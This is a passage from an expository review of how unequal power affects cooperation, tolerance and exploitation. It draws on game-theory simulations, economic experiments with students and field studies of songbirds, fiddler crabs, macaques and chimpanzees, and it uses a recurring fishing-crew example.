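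No agents die in these simulations either. A bully that drove its neighbours out of the bay before they learned to avoid it would keep everything it had taken, and they could no longer isolate it.

### What agents know about each other

Foley and colleagues' agents learn only from their own meetings. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) studied agents that can see more. They used the *Junior High Game*, in which each agent has a limited number of tokens that it can give to others, use to attack others or keep for its own defence. Rival coalitions and differences in power both develop from the history of play.

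In one version, agents could see only how the society as a whole behaved. They couldn't reward helpers or punish attackers individually, and cooperation collapsed. The winning strategy, keeping every token, could invade every other strategy Skaggs and Crandall considered.

Another version let agents track how each partner had treated them, so they could reciprocate help and retaliate against attacks. Most of the strategies were forms of reciprocity that differed in how they used spare tokens, such as giving them to random agents or favouring influential ones. Skaggs and Crandall also included the *Parasite*, which attacks one target with all its tokens until the target is too weak to be worth attacking, then moves on to another.

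Mixed societies developed towards cooperation unless they included Parasites, which settled at 30–40% of the population and coexisted with the cooperators. Parasites probably survived because an agent has to divide its tokens among many partners, while a Parasite can concentrate on one. If one token of defence cancelled one token of attack, an agent with ten tokens would have to keep them all to be safe from a Parasite with ten, leaving none for its partners. But Parasites need productive victims, so they probably run short of good targets as their numbers grow. Hawks in the Hawk-Dove game settle at a fixed share for a similar reason.

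The Parasite resembles the opportunist strategy, which could be stable in Colnaghi and colleagues' Snowdrift game but not in their Prisoner's Dilemma. But their agents met in pairs, so a weak agent couldn't get help from friends and an exploiter couldn't move on to a new victim.

In the third version, agents could observe dealings between others. Skaggs and Crandall found that this stabilised cooperation, partly through coalition-like protection, and allowed reputations to form. But limited exploitation of weaker agents was often advantageous, depending on the society's initial norms. Societies tended to become mostly cooperative with occasional exploitation, and those dominated by exploiters were often the most productive.

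Reputation doesn't necessarily favour tolerance. It helps the rowers if other crews think less of a crew that robs them. But if the other crews regard robbing rowers as normal, knowing who is weak and friendless helps them choose a target.

This evidence is thin. The three-page paper doesn't give the size of the populations, the rule that turns tokens into influence, or the starting norms under which exploitation benefits the exploiter. The 30–40% figure may depend on these missing details, so treating it as an estimate for other settings would be a mistake.

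### Punishing attacks on others

Agents that can see attacks on others can also punish the attackers. A hobby project called *Peace Or War Each Round* (POWER) tests what happens when some agents do this. Good First Issue's *josephius repositories*, a listing of open-source code, describes the program as an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with death, asymmetric power and aggressor reputation.

In POWER, an agent's points are also its power. They affect its payoffs, and it dies when they fall to zero. An agent that defects first against someone who isn't an aggressor gets a label that other agents can see. Three of the strategies are especially important:

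- *Opportunist* defects against weaker agents and plays tit for tat with the rest.
- *Enforcer* plays tit for tat but opens with a defection against anyone who carries the label.
- *Avenger* plays grim trigger and also retaliates against labelled agents that have never attacked it.

The developer reports that a typical run starts with 150 agents, of which 60 are nice in Axelrod's sense (never the first to defect), though some will strike first at a labelled aggressor. After 200 rounds, about 25% of the nice agents are alive, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. In a population of 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survive. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everyone else, and Enforcers can't reliably prevent it.

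The developer doesn't explain why Enforcers aren't enough, but the fishing crews' Prisoner's Dilemma suggests a reason. Take an Opportunist that has robbed weaker agents and now meets a stronger one that it has never attacked. Because its partner is stronger, the Opportunist plays tit for tat and opens by cooperating. Its payoffs over four rounds are:

| Stronger partner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
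|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **Enforcer** | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Avenger** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The tit-for-tat player keeps cooperating with an agent that exploits everyone weaker, because that agent hasn't defected against it. The Enforcer defects in the first round while the Opportunist cooperates. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other, and the Opportunist still earns an average of 1 point a round. Only the Avenger stops the Opportunist from earning points. POWER's payoffs change with the agents' points, so these totals won't match the program's, but two agents following these rules would make the same sequence of moves.

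The Opportunist therefore depends on strong partners that don't respond to how it treats the weak. It no longer depends on them once it is the strongest agent, which may be how a lone Opportunist sometimes wins.

### Alliances and false accusations

A visible label that everyone trusts is a generous assumption, and another version of POWER replaces it with alliances. Two agents that cooperate with each other become allies unless they are already enemies. If an agent suffers an unprovoked attack, all its allies treat the attacker as an enemy. The nice strategies still won the vast majority of runs.

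The developer also tried a version in which other agents blamed the victim for half of all such attacks. Opportunists won slightly more often and fewer nice agents survived, but the overall result was similar. This is probably because aggressors attack repeatedly, and one that attacks five times has only about a 3% chance of escaping blame every time. Victims also get the blame half the time, but an agent that robs everyone weaker is involved in more attacks than any one of its victims.

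POWER's results warrant caution because the developer published them informally and chose the mix of strategies, with nice agents making up 40% of the starting population. The reported results also measure which agents survive, and don't show whether a few Avengers could spread through a population of aggressors. A lone Avenger might do poorly because it would have no one to help it punish aggressors.

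If the survivors reproduced, Avengers could also become less common relative to nice agents that never punish attacks on others, since the two types behave alike once the aggressors are gone. If aggressors then returned, these nice agents would also avoid the losses that Avengers incur by punishing.

The Opportunist is also fairly easy to catch. It attacks as soon as it finds someone weaker, so it gets its label early, when others can still deal with it. A more patient aggressor would cooperate with everyone, and keep a spotless reputation, until it was strong enough to fight them all at once.

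### Fear and revenge

Punishment can arise without concern for victims. In *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, Patrzyk and Takáč (2017) simulated agents of unequal fighting strength that play a Prisoner's Dilemma and can fight afterwards. Agents tend to cooperate when they think their partner is stronger and defect when they think it is weaker. They remember who won the fights they lost or watched, pass this information on, and then overestimate the winner's strength.

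That overestimate makes mutual cooperation possible. If both agents judged their relative strength correctly, the stronger one would defect against the weaker. Both are likely to cooperate only if each thinks the other is stronger, which can happen when each has a reputation for toughness. Patrzyk and Takáč report that these mutual threats enforced cooperation and kept conflicts from escalating. A weak agent that has never won a fight in public gets little protection from this system, however well it has behaved.

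In a second model, bystanders could join fights. *Rangers* attack agents they have seen defecting, and *thugs* attack agents they have seen cooperating. Alliances made attacks more effective and encouraged agents to adopt common rules about whom to fight, and groups willing to attack rule-breakers maintained order. Patrzyk and Takáč's bystanders came to punish norm violators, but Skaggs and Crandall found that shared norms can also encourage attacks on the weak, so the ability to gang up can support either kind of rule.

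Revenge can also harm the population as a whole. *Violence and Revenge in Egalitarian Societies* (2005) describes a simulation in which 100 agents moved around a landscape with five food sources, shared, stole and had offspring. Violence and revenge made the population less likely to survive. In the populations that did survive, violence and revenge replaced hunger as the second most common cause of death, after old age. Survival improved significantly when large groups of agents took no part in violence, and fewer agents died in revenge attacks when agents tolerated transgressions.

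This result can be reconciled with POWER. Avengers help nice strategies outlast aggressive ones, but three quarters of the nice agents in a typical run still die. A strategy that punishes every attack can do much better than its rivals even when the population has become far smaller. POWER also compares strategies within a population, while the other result concerns the survival of the whole population.

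### When a coalition is worth joining

Allies and Avengers in POWER always join the fight, but real allies may prefer not to. Foley and colleagues point out that coalitions need coordination and communication, which themselves depend on stable cooperation, so they looked for a way to control bullies without coalitions.

The contest for the fishing ground illustrates the obstacle the allies face. Suppose the trawler crew has a strength of 7, each rowing crew has a strength of 3, and a side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. The prize is still 4 and the injury is still 6. Every crew on the losing side is injured, and helpers gain nothing directly from winning.

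| Rowing crews fighting together | Trawler crew's chance of winning | Trawler crew expects | Crew under attack expects | Each helper expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.0 | −3.0 | no helpers |
| 2 | 0.54 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.2 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 0.37 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −2.2 |

Two rowing crews are enough to deter the trawler crew if it believes both will fight. But in a single contest, the crew under attack doesn't gain by fighting unless it has three helpers, and the helpers always expect to lose. The alliance therefore has the same credibility problem as a lone crew that threatens to fight for ever.

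Future meetings can make helping worthwhile. Suppose that if everyone helps, the trawler crew afterwards shares the ground equally with each rowing crew on its own mornings, so each expects 2 per meeting. If a helper stays at home, the alliance ends and the rowing crews get nothing. With two crews, a crew that helps gives up 3.2 now to protect a future worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so helping is worthwhile if *w* is above about 0.62. With four crews, the threshold falls to about 0.53 because each helper runs less risk.

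Larger alliances have a different problem. If three crews could deter the trawler crew as well as four, one of the four can stay home and still benefit. The others would have to punish it for not helping, which would be a further burden on them. In an alliance of two, each crew knows that the protection would end if it stayed home.

The alliance also needs more crews as the gap in strength grows. If the trawler crew were nine times as strong as a rowing crew, it would take more than six rowing crews to make even a single fight unattractive to the trawler crew. A strong rival can prevent the alliance from forming by robbing one crew at a time and leaving the rest alone, as Skaggs and Crandall's Parasites do. To join the alliance, the crews it spares would have to risk a fight now over a danger that may never reach them.

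### Victims who cannot leave

Exit and punishment can substitute for each other in these simulations. In Foley and colleagues' model, nobody punishes bullies on anyone else's behalf, but bullies stay in the minority because the other agents can visit someone else. In Majeski's model, cooperators that never retaliate can win because they can refuse to deal with defectors. Agents in POWER have to deal with whomever they meet, and the nice strategies can't be sure of winning without Avengers.

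The hardest test for tolerance is a strong aggressor whose victims can die and can't leave. Majeski's grid includes death and lets only the richer side refuse, but he gave the advantages to cooperators. Foley and colleagues' bullies are strong, but their victims can't die, and they earn something even when they yield. Of these simulations, POWER comes closest to the hardest test, and the survival of its nice agents depends on having enough allies who will fight for someone else.

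The rowers' prospects therefore depend as much on the motorboat crew as on the trawler crew. If the motorboat crew keeps selling ice to a trawler crew that robs only rowing boats, the trawler crew loses nothing by robbing them. If the motorboat crew stops selling, it gives up that income to protect rowers who may never be able to help it in return.

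## Experiments with people

A simulated agent exploits weak partners if it is programmed to, but people have their own ideas about fairness and may treat a weaker partner better or worse than a model predicts. Experimenters usually recruit students, have them play anonymously for cash, and randomly give some of them an advantage.

Colnaghi and colleagues sort research on unequal power by the source of the advantage: payoffs, endowments (the subject of Hauser and colleagues' work), the force of punishment or the choice of partner. Their own model deals with unequal payoffs, and they report that experiments support the theory that this kind of inequality can stop cooperation from getting started. Other kinds of power have more complicated effects.

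### Extortion between equals

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) examines how people respond to an extortioner who has no advantage in power. Each participant played with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they met, yet they earned less than the generous co-players did because people refused to cooperate fully with them. This refusal reduced people's own earnings, but it reduced the extortioner's even more, as in the earlier numerical example.

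An extortioner may put up with the damage from a partner's retaliation if finishing ahead is worth something in itself. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which students with equal power played 49 rounds. In some games, a player could win a bonus by outscoring the partner, and in those games extortion withstood the partner's attempts to discipline it. A crew that can later turn a small lead into a decisive attack has a similar incentive.

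### Power to replace a partner

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group had more power. The 167 participants, first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, played 60 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Players earned 30 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 cents and the other got nothing.

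A central player played separate games with two partners, who didn't play each other. In 17 groups the same three people played throughout. The other 29 groups had a third partner, who sat out without pay, and after every ten rounds the central player could swap an active partner for the idle one. Nobody could replace the central player, so power in this experiment means being the only one who can choose partners.

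| | No replacement | Replacement, all groups | Replacement, 13 extortionate groups | Replacement, other 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central player cooperated** | 38.6% | 45.3% | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| **Partners cooperated** | 42.4% | 55.2% | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| **Central player earned per game played** | 20.7 cents | 24.3 cents | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| **Partners earned per game played** | 18.8 cents | 19.4 cents | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

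When central players could replace their partners, both sides cooperated more, especially the partners. The partners had good reason to cooperate, because central players replaced 51% of those who cooperated half the time or less, and only 17% of those who cooperated more often.

But the central player took most of the gain. Each game played generated 4.2 cents more than it did without replacement, and 3.6 cents of that went to the central player. Judging from the averages, a central player earned about €29 over the 60 rounds and a partner about €8, compared with €25 and €11 without replacement. Partners earned less mainly because three people now shared two places.

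Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the less cooperative partner earned less than the more cooperative one. Only one of the 17 central players without the power to replace met this definition, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. These 13 returned a partner's cooperation 43% of the time, while their partners reciprocated 78% of the time.

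Extortioners earned 17.1 cents per game above the 10 cents from mutual defection, and their partners earned 6.1 cents above it. The extortioners' gain was thus 2.8 times their partners', close to the multiple of three in the earlier example. This fits the earlier argument that extortion can last when only the strong side practises it, and here the victims had nobody else to cooperate with. A few partners resisted, but the central player usually soon replaced them. In the questionnaires, many of those who had resisted said they regretted it.

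However, extortion was less profitable than it looks. The extortioners earned more than central players in other groups, where cooperation was patchy, but less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have brought them. Some of their 5-cent advantage may also be luck, because Hilbe and colleagues identified extortioners from the way the games had gone. A central player who happens to get docile partners will earn more and will also fit the definition more easily.

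*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* shows that in an unequal game, extortioners can earn more than they would from mutual cooperation. One player chose how often to cooperate, and in some games the other could see that rate rather than only the resulting moves. When the rate was visible, extortioners who cooperated often enough (more than half the time in one version and more than three quarters in another) got more cooperation in return. The paper compares choosing this rate to making an offer in the ultimatum game.

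Sixteen of the 29 central players did not extort anyone, though they had the same power as the rest. On average they cooperated exactly as often as their partners and earned the same. If the 5-cent difference was the return on extortion, not extorting cost them about €6 each.

### Power to punish

Punishing a partner takes away money they already have, whereas replacing them takes away future income. For *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) recruited 120 people at University College London, with an average age of 22. Each played two games of 50 rounds, one with an equally strong partner and one with a stronger or weaker partner. Players earned 1 unit each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, that player gained 3 units and the other lost 2.

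After each round, either player could pay one unit to punish the other. This cost the target one unit if the punisher was weak and four if the punisher was strong. Bone and colleagues also let either player sit out a round, so that a strong player couldn't force a weak one to keep cooperating with a defector.

| | Weak, with weak partner | Weak, with strong partner | Strong, with strong partner | Strong, with weak partner |
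|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 70% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| **Punished a defector after cooperating** | 25% | 31% | 39% | 59% |
| **Punished a defector after also defecting** | 7% | 11% | 23% | 27% |
| **Punished a cooperator** | 3% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| **Sat out the round** | 12% | 19% | 8% | 4% |

Strong players cooperated a little less with weak partners than with strong ones. A strict opportunist would have defected against every weak partner, so these players were only slightly opportunistic. They were harsher when punishing. They often punished weak partners for defecting when they had just defected themselves, and in 9% of cases they punished a weak partner who had cooperated. Some of the punishment of cooperators may have been revenge for earlier rounds, but it was the closest to an unprovoked attack that this experiment allowed.

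Bone and colleagues chose not to analyse earnings, because the experimenter sets the costs and benefits more or less arbitrarily, but their figures allow a rough estimate for the unequal games. Before punishment, each side earned between 0.75 and 0.80 units a round. After punishment, the strong had about 0.5 units left and the weak had between −0.1 and 0.2, depending on how often both players defected in the same round. The weak earned almost nothing even though the two sides cooperated almost equally often, which may be why the weak sat out almost a fifth of the rounds.

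Bone and colleagues summarise a similar result by Nikiforakis and colleagues (2010), who made some players' punishment more effective in a public goods game. The stronger players contributed about as much as the weaker ones, punished more and earned more. Punishment also made low contributors give more. But players didn't learn who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate.

In Bone and colleagues' game, weak players sometimes retaliated against strong ones, although the researchers had expected them to be too cautious. When a strong partner had punished them for defecting but was now cooperating, weak players punished that partner 21% of the time and strong players 24% of the time. Nobody retaliated against a weak partner, probably because a weak partner's punishment hurt so little.

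These results suggest that the rowers' threat to fight back, which wasn't credible in the models, may be more believable when people make it. But the whole experiment had only 107 opportunities to retaliate, so the percentages are rough.

Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and strong players gained no extra cooperation by also punishing them. In some circumstances, punishment made defectors more likely to defect again and retaliate. A strong player who wanted cooperation therefore did best by cooperating without punishing, which is close to conditional tolerance.

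Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, followed this up with a game in which players chose how much to invest in cooperation. Colnaghi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that unequal power doesn't consistently undermine or promote cooperation.

### Power to demand payment

Punishment works better for the strong when it backs up a demand that the weak can't avoid. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes two earlier experiments of this kind. In one, pairs of players with unequal endowments played together for a limited number of rounds. One player demanded cash, and the other could pay or refuse. The first player could then punish a refusal.

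If players reason back from the last round, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody should punish a refusal, so nobody should pay. But the players who made demands punished refusals more often and more severely as they gained experience, and most of their targets paid.

In the other experiment, a senior and a junior worker had to finish a project together. The more the junior did, the less the senior had to do. The senior could suggest how much the junior should do, and a junior who disobeyed risked punishment. Seniors systematically exploited juniors, and did so more when one side knew more than the other.

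In the models, empty threats came mainly from weak players. Here strong players made threats that were just as empty in theory, and carried them out. People's willingness to pay for revenge helped them resist extortion in the 2014 experiment, but it can also make extortion work. Bone and colleagues, by contrast, found that strong players gained no cooperation by punishing weak ones. Their weak players could sit out a round or strike back, which probably explains much of the difference.

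### Power to decide for a group

Some people become more cooperative when they have power. In *Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma with Intragroup Power Dynamics* (2011), Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues had 68 students at Carnegie Mellon University play ten games of 50 rounds each. A student and a computer program formed one group, which played a Prisoner's Dilemma against a group of two other programs. Each group gained 1 point if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected. If only one group defected, it gained 4 points and the other lost 4.

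Both members of a group chose a move, but only the choice of the more powerful member, the leader, counted. The leader also took the larger share of any gain or loss. If the two had disagreed, a gain increased the leader's power and a loss reduced it.

Students cooperated 60% of the time when they were in power and 49% when they weren't. This is evidence against a simple rule that power corrupts. It doesn't show that the powerful are kind to the weak, because the leaders had no opportunity to exploit a weaker group. The other group had the same options as their own.

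Juvina and colleagues attribute the difference to what the players could learn. A leader who cooperates can start profitable cooperation with the other group, but a follower's choice changes nothing, so followers get less encouragement to cooperate. Part of the difference may come from how students gained power. When the opponents are willing to cooperate, a cooperative leader brings in gains and tends to stay in charge, which adds to the number of cooperative rounds recorded for leaders.

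The students' scores were positive on average by the end of a game. But their pay didn't depend on their scores, so the experiment is a weak test of whether they would be tempted to exploit the other side.

Juvina and colleagues also built a computer model of the students' decisions and had it play a version in which one member of each group always kept all the power. The model reached mutual cooperation much less often in this version. If people behaved the same way, the risk of losing power would restrain leaders, and having power would not be enough. However, no people played this version in the study, and in the original game the model cooperated more than the students did.

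### Attacks in larger groups

With more than two players, a strong player can choose whom to target and bystanders can take sides. The Junior High Game, the token game from the earlier simulations, allows both. Players gain power by accumulating popularity, because a popular player's tokens have more effect. The fastest way to gain popularity is to attack someone who neither defends nor retaliates.

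In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2025), eight experienced players took part in eight games, each with four people and four computer programs. Over the first 15 rounds, people gave away 60% of their tokens, kept 25% and used 15% to attack. The programs used 5% to attack and ended up slightly more popular on average. Some people were very aggressive and often lost popularity afterwards as their victims struck back.

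The 15% may be high for people in general. The programs had learned from 51 earlier games played mostly by people, and societies of these programs closely resembled human groups in a separate set of 15 games. The eight participants attacked more than either comparison would suggest.

In their simulation paper, Skaggs and Crandall describe societies that mostly cooperate and occasionally exploit weaker members, and they cite the human games as a match. The human figures support the claim that people mostly cooperate. But they do not break the attacks down by the target's strength, so the 15% doesn't show how often people attacked the weak or whether the weak were the usual victims.

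In one game, two people attacked each other in the ninth round. In the next round, the other two people and three of the four programs all joined the better-connected fighter against the other, who remained much weaker for the rest of the game. The Avengers described earlier side with whoever suffered an unprovoked attack, but these bystanders sided with the player who had more friends.

The study also casts doubt on whether conditional tolerance describes how people behave. Skaggs and Crandall tried to reproduce human play with programs that treated each player as that player had treated them in the previous round, but the resulting societies differed clearly from human ones. Programs that formed groups, helped fellow members and attacked outsiders came much closer, and a statistical test detected no difference between their societies and the human ones. If people choose targets partly by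 group, an outsider who behaves well is less safe than the theory of reciprocity implies.

Alliances can also create a power gap between equals. In *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), players started equal and formed friendly or hostile links. Allies could attack a victim at a cost and divide its resources. The group's total payoff was highest under peace, but groups ended up in bullying as well as in peace, as the model had predicted.

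### Rivals who stay in the game

Most of these participants were students or of student age, and they played for small sums, averaging £16.69 in Bone and colleagues' experiment. Their country may matter too, since Colnaghi and colleagues cite evidence that power affects cooperation differently in different countries. The games were also short, from 15 to 60 rounds, and anonymous, so nobody had to live with a bad reputation afterward.

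The larger difference between the experiments and the theory is that strong players could rarely eliminate a rival permanently and keep what it had. In Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, central players could replace a partner, but that partner could return ten rounds later. In Bone and colleagues' game, a player whose total fell to zero went bankrupt, but their partner then had to stop playing too, so a strong player who ruined a weak one lost the income from every remaining round.

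Such a rule makes the weaker side more valuable if it survives than if it is eliminated, and the theory predicts that patience favours tolerance when this is the case. Patience led to more conflict in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, which didn't protect the rivals in this way.

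## Observation: animals and states

Players in the laboratory could rarely get rid of a weaker rival and keep what it had. Animals and states sometimes can, and many of them live beside the same neighbours for years. But observers can't assign strength to them at random. A strong animal may also be older or better fed than a weak one, and a strong state may have better allies, so it's hard to tell whether the winners succeeded because they were aggressive or because they were strong enough to be aggressive with little loss.

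### Birds that remember who intruded

Male songbirds fight hard over territory boundaries in spring. Once they have settled a boundary, neighbours mostly ignore each other, but a stranger singing from the same spot provokes an attack. Biologists call this reduced aggression towards known neighbours the *dear-enemy effect*. It saves both birds time and energy and lowers their risk of injury. Some species treat neighbours more aggressively than strangers, which *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect* attributes to intense local competition or to quarrels between particular individuals.

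The dear-enemy effect doesn't by itself show that tolerance is conditional. A bird may ignore its neighbour because the neighbour already has a territory and is less of a threat than a stranger who needs one. If the tolerance is conditional, the bird should stop tolerating a neighbour that intrudes but continue to tolerate its other neighbours.

Godard (1993), in *Tit for tat among neighboring hooded warblers*, tested this in a North Carolina forest. Godard first played each male a recording of a neighbour's song near their shared boundary, and measured how quickly the male approached the loudspeaker, how near he came and how long he stayed. Godard then played the same song twice from at least 50 metres inside the male's territory, as if the neighbour had invaded, and repeated the boundary test at least 45 minutes later. Eight to ten days before or after, each male went through the same sequence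 with a different neighbour, except that the song played inside his territory was a stranger's.

Ten of the 12 males gave usable results. After a neighbour's apparent invasion, they came sooner and closer when they heard him at the boundary, and they stayed longer. After a stranger's invasion, their response to the neighbour hardly changed, so the birds weren't just agitated by being invaded. Hooded warblers apparently remember who invaded their territory as well as who won, which is all that the animals in the dominance models described earlier remember.

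Godard acknowledged another explanation, that an owner who hears a neighbour deep inside his territory may conclude that the neighbour has become keener to expand and prepare for a harder fight, without punishing anyone. It's also unclear whether the birds face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody had measured whether a male gains by expanding unopposed. Godard thought such a gain plausible, having found a few males with two mates, typically on very large territories. The experiment didn't test forgiveness, although Godard noticed no extra hostility between the neighbours on the following days.

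Hooded warblers migrate, so neighbours spend only part of the year together. Earlier research had found no such retaliation in species whose neighbours stay together for longer, and biologists wondered whether those species were more forgiving. *Good neighbour, bad neighbour* (Akcay, Wood and colleagues, 2009) repeated the test with song sparrows that live in the same place all year. The sparrows also responded more strongly to a neighbour who had seemed to intrude than to a neutral one. The researchers suggest that the owner has good reason to watch an intruding male because he may mate with the owner's partner.

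Song sparrows also react to intrusions on their neighbours. For *Indirect reciprocity* (2010), Akçay, Reed and colleagues fitted ten males in a Seattle park with radio transmitters. They played one neighbour's song from inside another neighbour's territory, where the tagged bird could hear it. Half an hour later they began playing each neighbour's song from that neighbour's own boundary. Eight males approached the apparent intruder, and three approached the victim. Males that had come closest to the simulated intrusion later responded most strongly to the intruder.

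This looks like the Avenger strategy in POWER, which retaliates against agents that have attacked others. But a sparrow may only be protecting himself, since a neighbour who invades another bird's territory could easily invade his. His wariness might still discourage intruders.

None of these experiments compared strong birds with weak ones. They show that territory owners stop tolerating a neighbour that breaks the peace, but not that a strong owner would tolerate a weak neighbour that keeps it. Males too weak to hold a boundary had probably lost their territories before the researchers mapped them, so the peaceful neighbours in these studies may already have shown they could fight.

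### Crabs that help a smaller neighbour

Strength is easier to see in fiddler crabs, because larger males usually win fights. On the mudflats near Darwin, Australia, males of one species each defend a territory about 10 centimetres across. According to Science News' *There are rules in fiddler crab fight club*, fiddler crabs need a deep burrow to hide from fish at high tide and to court females. A male who loses his burrow can replace it most quickly by evicting a slightly smaller male.

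Backwell and Jennions (2004), in *Animal behaviour*, found that an owner sometimes helps a neighbour fight off one of these homeless males. BioEd Online's *Fiddler crabs help weaker neighbours* reports that owners did this in about 6% of the fights they documented, and only for neighbours smaller than themselves.

The low figure partly reflects a lack of opportunity. Callander, Jennions and colleagues (2011) explain in *Even Weak Males Help Their Neighbours* that large males help when the intruder is bigger than the neighbour, who would probably lose alone, but smaller than the helper, who would probably win. When Booksmythe, Jennions and Backwell staged intrusions of this kind, residents helped in half of them. They were as likely to help a neighbour of another species as one of their own, so kinship can't explain the help.

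Backwell and Jennions argue that helping a neighbour can do a crab less harm than getting a new one. If the intruder wins, the helper has to settle the boundary again with a stronger crab. Suppose a small neighbour would lose his burrow in eight fights out of ten without help and in one out of ten with it. Helping then reduces the chance of getting a new neighbour by 0.7. If the effort and risk of helping amount to 1 unit of harm, helping is worthwhile if a new neighbour would do the helper more than about 1.4 units of harm.

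In the earlier example of rowing crews that gang up on a trawler, the helpers expected to lose because each was weaker than the attacker. Among the crabs, the helper is stronger than both the intruder and the resident it helps. Milner, Jennions and Backwell (2011) report in *Know thine enemy's neighbor* that intruders rarely win once a larger neighbour joins in. They also found that the size of a resident's neighbour affects whom homeless males choose to fight. A large neighbour may therefore deter many attacks on a small crab, which observers cannot count because they never happen.

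The large crab may also benefit when he courts. *Experimental evidence that immediate neighbors affect male attractiveness* found that males were more likely to attract females if they courted right beside smaller males.

By the earlier inequality, the stronger rival gains more from keeping its weak neighbour than from removing it. A large crab presumably has little use for a second burrow, and if the small crab disappears, a worse neighbour will take its place. The trawler crew would have a similar reason to protect the rowers if an empty corner of the bay would attract a second trawler.

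The large crab may not care how the small one has behaved, though, so this isn't quite conditional tolerance. *Investigating the 'dear enemy' phenomenon in the territory defence* describes an experiment that changed which crabs in a pair of neighbours held a territory. Residents fought longer and harder against crabs without a territory, even former neighbours. They seem to respond to whether the other crab has a burrow of his own, and to treat a familiar neighbour who loses his as a threat.

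### Strict and relaxed ranks in macaques

Neighbouring crabs can keep to their own burrows, but monkeys in a group have to share food and space with others that outrank them. The twenty or so species of macaque differ widely in how they do this. Primatologists describe rhesus and Japanese macaques as despotic. In these species, a low-ranking animal under attack usually flees or submits, bites can be severe, and opponents seldom reconcile afterwards. Tonkean and crested macaques, from the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, are among the more tolerant species. They have ranks too, but the target of an attack often protests or hits back, serious injuries are less common, and opponents reconcile far more often.

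These two patterns resemble the two outcomes in Matsumura and Kobayashi's model: dominance, and sharing backed by retaliation. Retaliation by low-ranking macaques may make high-ranking ones milder, but mild attacks could equally make low-ranking macaques more willing to fight back. The Sulawesi species are also close relatives that may have inherited their tolerance from a common ancestor, so they don't count as independent tests.

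### When numbers favour a raid

Chimpanzees provide the strongest case for aggression. Their communities defend territories against neighbours and sometimes kill members of other communities. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that these attacks kill 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, based on nine communities in five populations. In a community of 150, that would mean one such death every two to ten years. The paper describes these rates as comparable with rates of killing between groups of hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers.

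Power here means having more fighters present. John Mitani, who has studied the Ngogo chimpanzees in Uganda since the 1990s, told Popular Science (*Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*) that killings typically happen when the attackers have overwhelming numbers. At Ngogo, 10 to 20 chimpanzees often take part. They isolate a neighbour, pile on and hit it, and Mitani has seen victims die within 12 to 14 minutes. With ten against one, the attackers are almost certain to win, and a dead victim can't retaliate later.

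More males in a community should make such raids easier. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* cites a comparison by Wilson and colleagues in which communities with more males and higher density killed more often. Ngogo had the highest rate of any chimpanzee community under long-term study, at 1.38 killings a year. But Rekambo, a community in Gabon with only seven or eight adult males, had the second-highest rate, at 0.8 a year, so the number of males can't fully explain how often communities kill.

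### What the killings gained

Natural selection favours raids only if they leave the attackers with more surviving offspring. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested this among the chimpanzees at Ngogo in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*. Between 1998 and 2008, the community killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 it moved into that area, enlarging its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

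| | Three years before expansion | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Births** | 15 | 37 |
| **Chance that an infant died before age three** | 41% | 8% |
| **Offspring surviving to age three, for a female who lives to 50** | 2.2 | 7.4 |

At these rates, about 9 of the first 15 infants and 34 of the next 37 would reach the age of three. The community therefore gained about 25 more surviving infants in three years than in the three years before, more than the number of neighbours it had killed in over a decade. Males did nearly all the killing, and they shared in the gain because males of the group fathered all the infants.

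The team considered whether a better fruit supply could explain the change, but the proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion. They think mothers were better nourished because they had more land and less competition within the group. Infants may also have been safer because fewer neighbours were left to kill them.

The estimated risk of infant death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 21.5. It also comes from one community and one expansion, without a similar community that didn't expand for comparison. If the three years before 2009 happened to be unusually bad for infants, some of the improvement would have happened without the expansion.

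Ngogo was also unlikely to show that aggression fails, because it was an exceptionally large community, with 154 members at the start of the later period. A small community that raided its neighbours and lost its males in return would probably have fewer infants, and biologists would have less reason to keep studying it once it had shrunk. No one tracked the births that the victims' communities lost. The attackers did well, but the study can't show whether a population in which every community raids does better than one in which none does.

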